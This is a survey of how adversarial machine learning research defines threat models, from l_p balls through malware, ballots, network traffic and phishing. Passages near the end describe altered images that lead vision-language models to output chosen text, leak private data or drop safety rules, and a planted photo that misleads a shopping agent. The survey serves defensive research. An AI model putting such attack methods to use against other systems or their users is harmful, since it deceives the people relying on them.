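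## Action spaces: what an adversary is allowed to submit

A ball small enough that no change within it alters the correct label makes a sound test of a classifier, but a real adversary will stay inside the ball only if something requires it. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "action space" for the set of inputs an adversary may submit. The action space, together with the adversary's goal and knowledge, forms the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues sort action spaces into five kinds by where the input comes from and what it must still look like or do.

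### The five spaces

Let X be the set of all valid inputs, x the starting point and x′ the input that the adversary submits.

| Action space | As a set | Starting point | People to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | I(x) = {x′ : nobody can tell x′ from x} | received | anyone who compares x′ with x |
| Content-preserving perturbation | P(x) = {x′ : x′ has the same content as x} | received | nobody |
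| Non-suspicious input | N = {x′ : x′ looks like a real input} | chosen, or none | an observer who sees only x′ |
| Content-constrained input | C(m) = {x′ : x′ carries the payload m} | chosen, or none | nobody |
| Unconstrained input | X | chosen, or none | nobody |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade a program that compares streams with the original broadcast. The stream must still show that match, so the action space is P(x). The viewers side with the pirate and will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person is in the same position, except that the people who see them are neutral.

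The scenarios for non-suspicious inputs need an observer who could become suspicious. An adversary might hide a command to unlock a door or buy something in a voicemail or television advertisement that a voice assistant hears. This fits the non-suspicious category only if somebody is in the room and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. In another scenario, a camera system checks faces against a watchlist of banned people, while guards who don't know those faces watch for odd behaviour. Any banned person may try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the attack is unconstrained.

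Spam and malware are content-constrained. Spam must deliver its advertisement and malware must run, but attackers can write either from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the unconstrained case with a thief who has stolen a phone that unlocks by face recognition and may show the camera anything. The thief still has to build a physical object, but they treat such practical limits as a separate matter.

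"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling scenario for indistinguishable perturbations. Many adversaries would benefit from a change that is harder to notice, because they could deny it more easily or use it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different input.

### Which spaces contain which

If x carries the payload m, then

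$$I(x) \subseteq P(x) \subseteq C(m) \subseteq X$$

because an input that looks exactly like x has the same content, and that content includes m. If x looks real, I(x) also lies inside N. The chain can break when the payload is something that a program does. A malware file with one altered byte may look the same to anyone who glances at it, yet crash when it runs.

N has no fixed relation to P(x) or C(m). For example, a boxing match inside a thick purple border has the right content but looks odd, and an ordinary holiday photo looks real even though it doesn't contain an advertisement.

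A classifier that makes no errors in a set of inputs also makes none in any subset. Robust accuracy is harder to carry over from one action space to another, because it is an average over images drawn at random, and some adversaries can choose their image. The best classifiers on CIFAR-10 have a robust accuracy of about 75% at 8/255, so an adversary who receives one random image has about a 25% chance that the ball around it contains an error. If the adversary can choose among ten unrelated images, the chance that at least one of the ten balls contains an error is about 94%.

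### Goal, knowledge and order of play

Gilmer and colleagues built on earlier taxonomies. Starting in 2006, Barreno and colleagues separated attacks on the training data from attacks on the finished model. They also distinguished a spammer who wants to get any content through a filter from one with a particular message to deliver. Papernot and colleagues distinguished targeted from untargeted attacks and classified attacks by how much the attacker knows.

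Biggio and Roli note that in older security literature, "targeted" can also describe an attack on a particular user or sample. They divide an adversary's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Even a black-box adversary needs to know something about the features. For example, adding code that never runs can fool a malware detector that scans files, but not one that monitors programs as they run.

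The order of play can matter as much as the action space. If the adversary has to commit to a method first, its outputs form a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. If the defender moves first, the adversary can study the finished model, so the defence has to withstand every permitted method. Biggio and Roli call the first kind of defence reactive and the second proactive.

Many papers on detecting adversarial examples did not specify whether they meant detection as a proactive or a reactive defence. Carlini and Wagner's attacks showed that several detectors failed as proactive defences, but left open whether they could work as reactive ones. Gilmer and colleagues interpret the standard research rules as requiring a proactive defence.

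In practice, attackers and defenders often adapt to each other repeatedly. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones to get past text filters, and in 2005 they began putting the message inside an image. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. The spammers then added noise to their images, making them look much like the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep spam programs out. A filter can be useful for a while even if it doesn't resist every possible message.

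### Where the l_p ball fits

Under the standard rules, the adversary receives a random test image and may submit anything in the l_p ball around it. Of the five action spaces, I(x) is the closest to this ball. A small enough ball lies inside I(x) but excludes some of the subtle changes that I(x) allows, such as shifting the image by one pixel. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the resulting images was within the l_p budgets it considered.

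Raising ε to include them would also allow obvious changes. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and how much they care, which ε does not represent.

The ball fits the other four spaces less well, because three of them don't require a starting point and the fourth, P(x), allows far larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the MNIST network from Mądry's group, whose robust accuracy at an l_∞ budget of 0.3 is close to 90% under the strongest attacks. They let an attack make any change to background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, in a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

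### Rotations, shifts and patches

Other sets can be defined just as exactly as the ball. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the adversary turn the image by an angle θ and then shift it by u pixels across and v pixels down:

$$\{\,T(x; u, v, \theta) : |u| \leq k,\; |v| \leq k,\; |\theta| \leq 30^\circ\,\}$$

The limit k is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet, roughly a tenth of the image's width in each case. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so this set belongs with P(x) rather than I(x).

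The adversary chooses only three numbers, two for the shift and one for the angle, compared with 3,072 in an l_∞ attack on CIFAR-10. The attack can therefore try every combination in a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles, 775 in total. This search reduced the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

Gradient steps worked much worse than the grid because the loss has many poor local maxima over rotations and shifts, so a tester who relied on PGD here would overestimate robustness. In the l_∞ balls that Mądry and colleagues studied, the local maxima were nearly equal. Training against l_∞ perturbations did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts, and combining the two kinds of change lowered accuracy further. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a majority vote over several transformed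 copies of each image worked better. This defence kept 56% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 34% for ordinary training on randomly transformed images.

Newer models still have trouble with shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested DINOv2, a large vision model, on one-pixel shifts. DINOv2's answer stayed the same for fewer than 85% of random shifts, and it stayed the same under the worst shift for fewer than 63% of images.

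A patch attack replaces one region of the picture and leaves the rest alone. If the region R has at most k pixels, the action space is

$$\{\,x' \in X : x'_i = x_i \text{ for every pixel } i \text{ outside } R\,\}$$

Every image changed only within a patch of k pixels is within an l_0 budget of k, but that budget would also allow changes to k scattered pixels. Viewers can easily see a patch, and they can still name the object if the patch does not cover it.

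### Learned perceptual distances

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to define I(x) directly. They start from a true perceptual distance d*, which measures how different two images appear to people. Nobody can compute d*, so they replace it with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal values of a neural network:

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \leq \epsilon$$

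To compute φ(x), a program runs the image x through the network and collects the values in every layer. At each position in a layer, it scales the vector of values to length 1. It then divides by the square root of the layer's area (width × height), so that large layers don't dominate, and joins the results into one vector.

Projecting onto this set is hard because it is not convex. The strongest of their attacks therefore maximises the Carlini-Wagner margin and subtracts a penalty for any distance beyond ε. It cut the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier they tested to 2.4% accuracy. (ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet.)

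They also trained a network against a faster version of this attack and tested it on five other kinds of change: l_∞, l_2, small spatial distortions, recolouring and JPEG compression. The network correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five, compared with 12.3% after l_2 training and 0.5% after l_∞ training. This is good evidence that the perceptual set covers more kinds of change than the l_2 or l_∞ ball.

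How well LPIPS matches human vision is less certain. In their own survey of seven kinds of perturbation, LPIPS agreed well with people's judgements, but Sen and colleagues had earlier found that network-based distances matched such judgements poorly. Since LPIPS is computed from a network, an attack may also find images that are close under LPIPS but look different to people.

### Text edits and features that an adversary can change

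Letters are discrete, so an adversary can't change one slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness. A natural action space for text is the set of messages reachable in at most k edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a character or word. This set grows quickly with k. A message of 200 letters has 5,000 variants with one letter replaced and about 12 million with two. Limiting the number of edits, as l_0 does for pixels, can make sense for text, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt early work on spam from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for such a limit.

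Malware is harder because the classifier usually sees a list of features computed from the program. An attack may find a vector of features that fools the classifier, but there may be no working program with those features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) therefore defines the action space by what the adversary can do to the program itself. If z is the program, φ computes its features and 𝒯 is the set of permitted transformations, the classifier can receive

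$$\{\,\varphi(T(z)) : T \in \mathcal{T}\,\}$$

The set 𝒯 might allow adding code but not removing it, and every transformation must preserve what the program does. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) mentions that a change made to alter one feature often alters others. An l_p ball around φ(z) represents none of these constraints.

### Ballots

Ballot counting comes close to requiring imperceptible changes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) considers an adversary who controls the printing of ballots and wants a classifier to read an empty bubble as filled. The bubble must look empty because the voter will inspect the ballot and fill it in. Strictly, the input only has to be non-suspicious, since the voter never sees a clean copy to compare it with. But voters know what an empty bubble looks like, so this requirement differs little from imperceptibility in practice.

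In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) set their budgets by having six US election-security experts look at printed examples and vote on which changes were imperceptible. For greyscale bubble images of 40 by 50 pixels, the resulting budgets were 16/255 for l_∞, 2 for l_2, 20 for l_1 and one pixel for l_0.

The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers under white-box attacks, first on the digital images and then after printing and scanning.

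| Classifier | l_∞, digital | l_∞, printed | l_2, digital | l_2, printed | l_1, digital | l_1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94.6% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half the test bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a score near 50% often means that the classifier read every bubble as filled, which is enough for this adversary to succeed.

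The budget limits the change to the digital file, but the voter sees a printed ballot and the classifier receives a scan of it. On VGG-16, printing made the l_∞ attack ineffective, while the l_1 attack still worked on many bubbles. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) used the same expert budgets against classifiers whose parameters the adversary does not know. Under Square Attack, ResNet-20's accuracy was 0.4% on digital images and 100% on printed ones. Under an l_1 attack made on a substitute network, its accuracy was 93.8% on digital images and 60.4% on printed ones, perhaps partly because the substitute for the printed test had been trained on scans. The l_p budget is a suitable limit on what the voter sees, but its effect on the classifier has to be measured after printing.

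The adversary's goal is to change an election result rather than a single label. Suppose the adversary supports candidate A and prints a faint pattern in A's bubble. Voters for A fill in that bubble anyway, so the pattern doesn't change their votes. If a voter leaves the race blank, A gains a vote. If a voter chooses B, the classifier reads both bubbles as filled, and in the worst case officials discard the ballot.

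In a race where 45% of voters choose B, 43% choose A and 12% choose nobody, an ordinary ballot adds 0.02 votes to B's lead on average, and an altered one subtracts 0.55. Altering 3.5% of the ballots would therefore produce an expected tie. By Kamal and colleagues' formula, altering about 4.4% of the ballots in a race with 100,000 voters would give A a 95% chance of winning, if every altered bubble reads as filled. These studies concern a possible future system, since US elections have not yet fully adopted machine learning.

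### Network traffic and phishing pages

An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, divides the features of such a record into three groups. The adversary can set some directly, such as the destination port and the size of outgoing packets. Others, such as the average rate of traffic, change only with sustained behaviour, and the rest depend on the remote server or the network. Li allows changes only to the directly controllable features, a set D:

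$$\{\,x+\delta : \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin D,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\,\}$$

D has 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset. Li certifies this smaller space by adding random noise only to the features in D. To cover an l_∞ budget of 0.05 on 14 features, a certificate needs an l_2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19. On two of the three datasets, 55% to 100% of records had a certificate large enough for this budget.

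With noise on every feature, the classifier declined to answer up to 68% of the time. The large apparent gain from restricting the noise to D came mostly from using the same kind of noise in training and testing. When Li matched the two, noise on a random set of features did about as well as noise on D.

The choice of features reflects what an adversary can do, but the size of ε does not. Some of the features in D are flags with a value of 0 or 1, which an adversary can switch at will. Switching one changes it by 1, but the largest ε Li considers is 0.30, so an adversary in this threat model cannot switch the flags even though they are classed as controllable.

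In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) borrow more from image research by allowing every feature of a traffic record or phishing page to move by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They acknowledge that this can produce impossible traffic records, such as one with more bytes than its packets could carry. They consider the changes to phishing pages more realistic because the adversary builds the page.

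That is true of the adversary's control but not of the budget. By their description, the 48 phishing features each take two or three values. A two-valued feature has a standard deviation of at most half the gap between its values, so switching values is a change of at least two standard deviations. With three equally spaced values, moving from one to the next is a change of at least one. A change of 0.3 standard deviations therefore never reaches another value that a real page could have. Square Attack lowered one classifier's average accuracy across the budgets to 36%, from 98% on unaltered pages, but the inputs that caused the drop do not correspond to any page.

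### Vision-language models

Fox and colleagues also took their rules from image classification when they attacked LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. Their adversary knows the whole model, may change only the picture, and tries to get any wrong answer to a fixed question. They chose l_∞ budgets from 2/255 to 255/255 without describing who would want such errors or who would look at the picture.

At a radius of 255/255, the ball contains every valid image, so the adversary could replace the photograph with a blank. LLaVA still answered 51.4% of questions correctly. Some questions may be easy to guess, but the attack was probably also far from the worst case. For Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so worst-case accuracy on the same questions cannot rise with the radius. Different samples of questions may explain part of the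 difference, but the model's apparent robustness to large changes is at least partly due to a weak attack.

The adversary's goal is clearer in other attacks that Fox and colleagues review. In one, pictures altered by 1/255 to 64/255 made LLaVA output a chosen message or reveal private information. If an adversary plants such a picture for somebody else to use, it has to look harmless, but the victim has no original to compare it with. The picture is therefore a non-suspicious input, and the adversary can start from any picture. Users who want a model to ignore its safety rules have nobody to deceive, so their pictures don't have to look harmless. Another study got unsafe answers from LLaVA with pictures that were related to the forbidden question and had no adversarial perturbation.

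## The dispute over the standard rules and the rules proposed for research

Papers that propose l_p defences often open with a security threat, such as a car misreading a road sign. They then test a model under the standard rules, where the adversary receives a random test image and may alter it within a ball. Few of them explain how the threat leads to the test. The argument they rely on goes roughly like this:

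1. Some people have reason to fool deployed models.
2. They have to do it by making small changes to an input that they did not choose.
3. An l_p ball contains the changes available to them.
4. A model with fewer errors in the ball is therefore safer.

When Gilmer and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2018, they had to infer the rules used in more than fifty papers from informal descriptions and test procedures. They accepted that people attack deployed models, citing spam and malware as everyday examples, but disputed the rest. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with part of the criticism and explained why in the same paper.

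### Attackers with easier methods

The most common example is a stop sign that someone has altered so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can instead knock the sign down, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers therefore have to build cars that cope with missing and misleading signs even when there is no attacker.

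Attacks on road signs do work outside the laboratory, though. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The method can alter speed-limit signs so that people are less likely to notice the change. Knocking over a speed-limit sign would not make a car read a higher limit, so it is a less complete substitute for the attack here, although an attacker could paste a different number over the old one.

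*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) later tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly have a spatial memory for signs they have already detected, so an attack that hides a sign has to work from the moment the sign comes into view.

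Papernot and colleagues had suggested that an adversary could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount than the one written. But the cash machine keeps a picture of the cheque, and a bank teller who compares it with the transaction will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. A traditional forgery might fool the teller as well as the network.

Other scenarios fail for the same reason. A driver who gets a traffic camera to misread a licence plate only ensures that a person will look at the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes every photograph of the plate would also keep the person from reading it. At a checkpoint with a guard, a good prosthetic disguise works better than patterned glasses that fool only the face-recognition system.

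*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found similar weaknesses in supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, a successful attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them.

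Real attackers may also use cruder methods than researchers do. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), Apruzzese and colleagues noted that there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Still, a defence that has only faced crude attacks may be weak. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. They suggested that the detector's nonlinear design made it robust. They later used a gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

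### Small changes to an input they did not choose

Malware authors do attack classifiers, but they don't follow the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers that defended malware detectors against l_0 changes, which alter a limited number of the features the detector extracts from a file. A malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious file or to care how many of the defender's features change. Some malware authors already encrypt the harmful part of a program and give each copy a different decryption routine.

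A limit on changes makes more sense if the features are costly to alter. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect detector can be useful if evading it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. The limit should then be on the attacker's total cost, which an l_0 count measures only if every feature costs the same to change.

*AdVersarial* (November 2018) is the most direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues. It studies ad-blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance, as a person would, and calls them a "perfect example" of a case where limiting the attacker to imperceptible changes to a given input is "entirely appropriate". A website wants its visitors to see the normal advertisement and the ad-blocker to miss it. If other companies supply the advertisements, the website also doesn't choose the input it starts from. The attack has to fit into the parts of the page that the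 website controls, and keep working when other parties change the rest.

This is a convincing example of an adversary with a real motive and a given starting point, but a less convincing case for invisible changes. Visitors have no unaltered advertisement to compare with, and a website would probably accept a visible border if that got its advertisements through. The website prefers invisible changes for commercial reasons, and can make them more visible if fainter ones fail.

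### Robust in the ball, wrong outside it

Even an adversary who has to preserve a picture's content has many options outside the epsilon ball. Gilmer and colleagues cut the MNIST network's accuracy to 0% with background changes and fooled it in a median of six tries with random lines. They meant these two attacks to stand in for a real threat, in which someone wants to get a compromising picture of a particular person past an automatic filter. The attacker has to keep the person recognisable but can change the rest of the picture.

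The network's claimed robustness covers only l_∞ changes of up to 0.3. These results do not refute that claim, but they show that it does not imply safety against anyone who can alter a background. Raising the limit would not fix this, because a ball big enough to include the background changes would also contain images of other digits.

### The test set attack

The simplest adversary submits ordinary inputs, unchanged, until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If the model misclassifies a fraction e of such inputs, the attack takes 1/e tries on average. Many defences raise e, which makes this attack easier.

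The table applies this to CIFAR-10, using the clean and robust accuracies of the best ordinary model and the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard. It assumes that an attack within the ball always works on the ordinary model.

| Adversary | Average tries, ordinary model | Average tries, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| submits unaltered images | 200 | 16 |
| alters each image by up to 8/255 | 1 | 4 |

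The defence makes the unskilled adversary's work about twelve times easier and the skilled adversary's work about four times harder. An adversary who can use both methods will choose the faster, which takes one try against the ordinary model and four against the robust model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anything that raises test error "should be assumed to make a system less secure". This is right for adversaries who cannot compute perturbations, but too general for those who can.

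But unskilled adversaries are common. *Not Hotdog*, a smartphone app that reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog, was reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for its failures and found that people with no apparent expertise had fooled it with objects such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The test set attack requires an adversary who can choose the input and try repeatedly. Someone who wants to stream a particular boxing match cannot choose another programme instead, and a social media site might ban a user after one prohibited upload.

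In some settings, a model's ordinary errors are linked to its errors in the ball. Gilmer and other colleagues had proved that on one artificial high-dimensional dataset, even a very small test error means that small l_2 changes can cause errors. An adversary could reliably find these errors even when the model misclassified fewer than one random input in 100 million. On such data, a defence can make the model much more robust in l_2 only by greatly reducing its ordinary errors, but nobody had shown that the same is true for photographs.

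### What a certificate adds

A proof of robustness within the ball does not guarantee that a deployed system answers correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers usually certify images whose correct label they know, whereas a deployed model receives only the image somebody submits. Suppose a program certifies that its answer is constant within a distance r of the submitted image x′. If the adversary moved the image by less than r, the original image x would have received the same answer, so the alteration achieved nothing. If the adversary moved it further, x′ may lie well inside a region with the wrong label, and the certificate then guarantees only that nearby images receive the same wrong label.

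A certificate helps only if the adversary keeps to the limit, and even then the certified label may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label with 75% confidence can be certified on every image but is useless. Cullen and colleagues add that an adversary who can see the certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be and can search elsewhere. They warn that users who hear the word "guarantee" may leave out other protections.

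### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues argue that if nobody knows what an attacker can do, a model with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees. He argues that in ordinary use, how often the model makes errors matters, not how much of the input space they fill. In security, he adds, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, work repeatedly and carry over to other models.

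Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method. For each image it produces one perturbed image, which is a single point and so has no volume. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it, and the adversary can compute it in one step. A defence that removed these predictable errors could improve security even if it added errors elsewhere, provided the new ones were harder to find.

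Goodfellow also rejected ordinary test accuracy as the sole guide, because a test set drawn at random may not resemble the conditions a model will face in use. Clean accuracy measures how a model performs when attackers are never present, and robust accuracy measures how it performs when they always are. Instead of optimising for only one, designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose the model that makes the fewest errors overall.

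### When a defence pays off

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) estimated the accuracy of a defence under attack on ImageNet. The defence adds a penalty to adversarial training when the network gives different logits to an image and its altered version. Under targeted l_∞ attacks of up to 16/255 and at most 10 steps, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.7%. Adversarial training raised this to 3.9%, and adding the penalty raised it to 27.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, to 72%.

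Let q be the share of inputs that are attacks, G the clean accuracy that the defence loses and B the accuracy that it gains under attack. The defence reduces the total number of errors if

$$q > \frac{G}{G+B}$$

Kannan and colleagues put this threshold at 7.1%. If they used the accuracies above, B is 27.2 points and, at that threshold, G is about 2.1 points. Adversarial training without the penalty was never the best choice, because the ordinary network made fewer errors when attacks were rare and the new defence made fewer when they were common.

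The formula gives all errors equal weight. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B counts ten times as much and the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Differences in harm can also favour the undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues mention spam filters, where losing an important email is worse than letting a spam message through.

The calculation is sound, but it relied on a robustness figure that did not hold, at least for the models the team released. In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked those models with up to 1,000 steps of PGD in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced their target label. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

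If the gain under attack is only 0.6 points and the loss on clean inputs is still 2.1, attacks would have to make up more than about 78% of all inputs before the defence raised overall accuracy. The thresholds for the most robust RobustBench models are much lower, at about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet. These figures apply only to attackers who stay inside the ball.

### The l_p ball as a toy problem

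The other main argument for the standard rules is that the norm ball is an exercise with a measurable result. Kannan and colleagues called it a simplified task that suits benchmarks, and wrote that their defence was not yet sufficient for a real system. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it this way in 2014. Researchers could copy an image's label to nearby images and score a model automatically, and they hoped that a solution would also work on harder problems.

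By 2018 that hope looked weak, because the best methods trained directly on perturbations from the ball and their robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow still argued that work on small perturbations is useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and that it might help security later.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) separates two purposes of a limit on the adversary. The limit can describe a practical constraint, such as the need to avoid detection, or it can make defences comparable, since an adversary with no limits can usually defeat any of them. Most of the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues concerns the first purpose. An l_p budget can make defences comparable even if no attacker would keep to it, and its use in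 many papers suggests that it does.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness in the ball a necessary but not sufficient condition. This is true of perfect robustness in a small enough ball, but no current image classifier is perfect. Of two imperfect models, the one with fewer errors in the ball can have more errors elsewhere, so a designer cannot use the condition to choose which one to deploy.

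### The proposed rules

Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim to improve security do the following:

- **State the threat model.** A paper should set out the adversary's goal, knowledge and action space, and whether the adversary can study the finished model.
- **Start from a real system.** At least one real product or service should face the threat, ideally with attacks that have already happened.
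- **Justify the starting point.** If a troll can post any offensive picture, a test should allow any offensive picture as a start.
- **Account for lost clean accuracy.** If a defence causes more ordinary errors, its designers should explain why the application can tolerate them.
- **Test on held-out transformations.** Researchers should train on some kinds of content-preserving change and test on others.

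Researchers who cannot meet these conditions can drop the security claim and present their work as a contribution to machine learning, because errors caused by small perturbations are still worth removing.

Their model of good practice is a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley. Spammers were misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and the three researchers designed a classifier to withstand such misspellings. It could not stop every possible message, but it addressed an attack that was common at the time.

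Held-out transformations were proposed because robustness within an l_p ball is hard to measure, and weak searches for adversarial examples had made many defences look strong. Accuracy on rotated, recoloured or partly covered pictures is an average that anyone can estimate by sampling. Holding some transformations out of training tests whether the model copes with changes it was not trained on. Training on one kind of change can solve only that kind, as when neural networks learned to read the distorted text in CAPTCHAs better than people.

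Gilmer and colleagues don't expect a model that passes such a test to withstand an intelligent adversary, because random changes affect models much less than optimised changes do. They see the test as a first step, since a model that fails on random changes will also fail against someone who searches among them.

They also advise designers to consider the whole system as well as the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which alerts the owner to hidden commands. Apple's face unlock uses a depth map as well as a picture, so an altered picture alone is not enough to unlock the phone.

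### How far researchers have followed the rules

The criticism has recurred. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it still unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) objected that researchers attack isolated models and assume invisible changes, while real attackers face whole systems and don't need their changes to be invisible.

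Some recent work does start from a real system, such as the commercial traffic-sign tests and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). The malware paper also considers the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. It assumes that they would make random changes, keep the best candidate and otherwise search in much the same way.

The ballot studies specify a threat model more fully. US voting standards forbid manufacturers from making their specifications proprietary, and earlier researchers took this to mean that an adversary would know the classifier's parameters. Acharya and colleagues thought that assumption too broad and considered three weaker adversaries. The first sees only the classifier's labels, the second also sees its probabilities, and the third uses the labels to train a substitute. They then printed and scanned 20,000 altered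 bubbles instead of relying on digital files. Their starting point is easy to justify because the adversary has to work with the blank bubble on the ballot.

Some researchers still use the older motivation. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues defined adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes, called them a security flaw and limited them to an l_p ball. They also study them because such errors reveal a difference between a network's internal representations and human perception, a reason that applies even without an attacker. Cullen and colleagues treat the radius of a certified ball as a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack is, and cite Gilmer and colleagues in support, although Gilmer and colleagues had called l_p distance a poor proxy for what people see.

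Researchers have only partly adopted the rule on clean accuracy. Bunzel found that papers on robust models normally report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an ordinary model's. On the four RobustBench leaderboards, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, and one CIFAR-10 model was 54.8 points below. A company that learns only that a model has 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether the protection lowered it by two points or ten. Even with that comparison, somebody has to argue that the drop is acceptable in a particular application.

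Some researchers test models on kinds of change not seen in training. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, for example, use five kinds. But the leaderboards still rank models by their robustness to attacks under a fixed norm and budget.

The largest change came with research on language models, where attackers are almost always allowed to use any input, as Rando and colleagues describe. The l_p ball made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A rule that a model must never explain how to build a bomb applies to every input, so there is no original input to stay close to. This adversary is more realistic, but the results are harder to measure. Somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and people still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do.

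Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. therefore want some research to return to narrow, measurable problems like the l_p ball. Rando et al. also ask every paper to state whether it studies real vulnerabilities or aims at scientific understanding, and readers to judge it by that aim. Gilmer et al. made a similar request seven years earlier.

### Cases that need nearly invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a realistic case for the standard rules might still appear. The best candidate now is altered ballots, which Kamal and colleagues studied for a possible future voting system. A voter would probably report a visible mark, so the changes would have to be hard to see. But the attack has the same weakness as the altered cheque, because anyone recounting the ballots by hand would see the empty bubbles.

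Another candidate is an artist who makes small changes to pictures before posting them, so that AI models cannot easily learn from them or imitate their style. This fits the idea of small changes to a given input better than most attacks do, because the artist wants to publish a particular picture and have it look almost unchanged. However, the artist may accept some visible texture in return for stronger protection, so the limit depends on the artist's taste. The changes also often target a model's training, which the standard rules don't cover, rather than its answer to a finished picture. The "adversary" here is the artist seeking protection, who would be worse off if the model were more robust.

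Attacks on pictures that people see and AI agents also process are closer to conventional attacks. For example, someone could post a product photograph that looks normal to shoppers but misleads the agent that buys on their behalf. A visible pattern might make people suspicious, so the change has to be discreet. If people know the original, as with a famous news photograph, the change has to be nearly invisible. Otherwise, the picture only has to look genuine.

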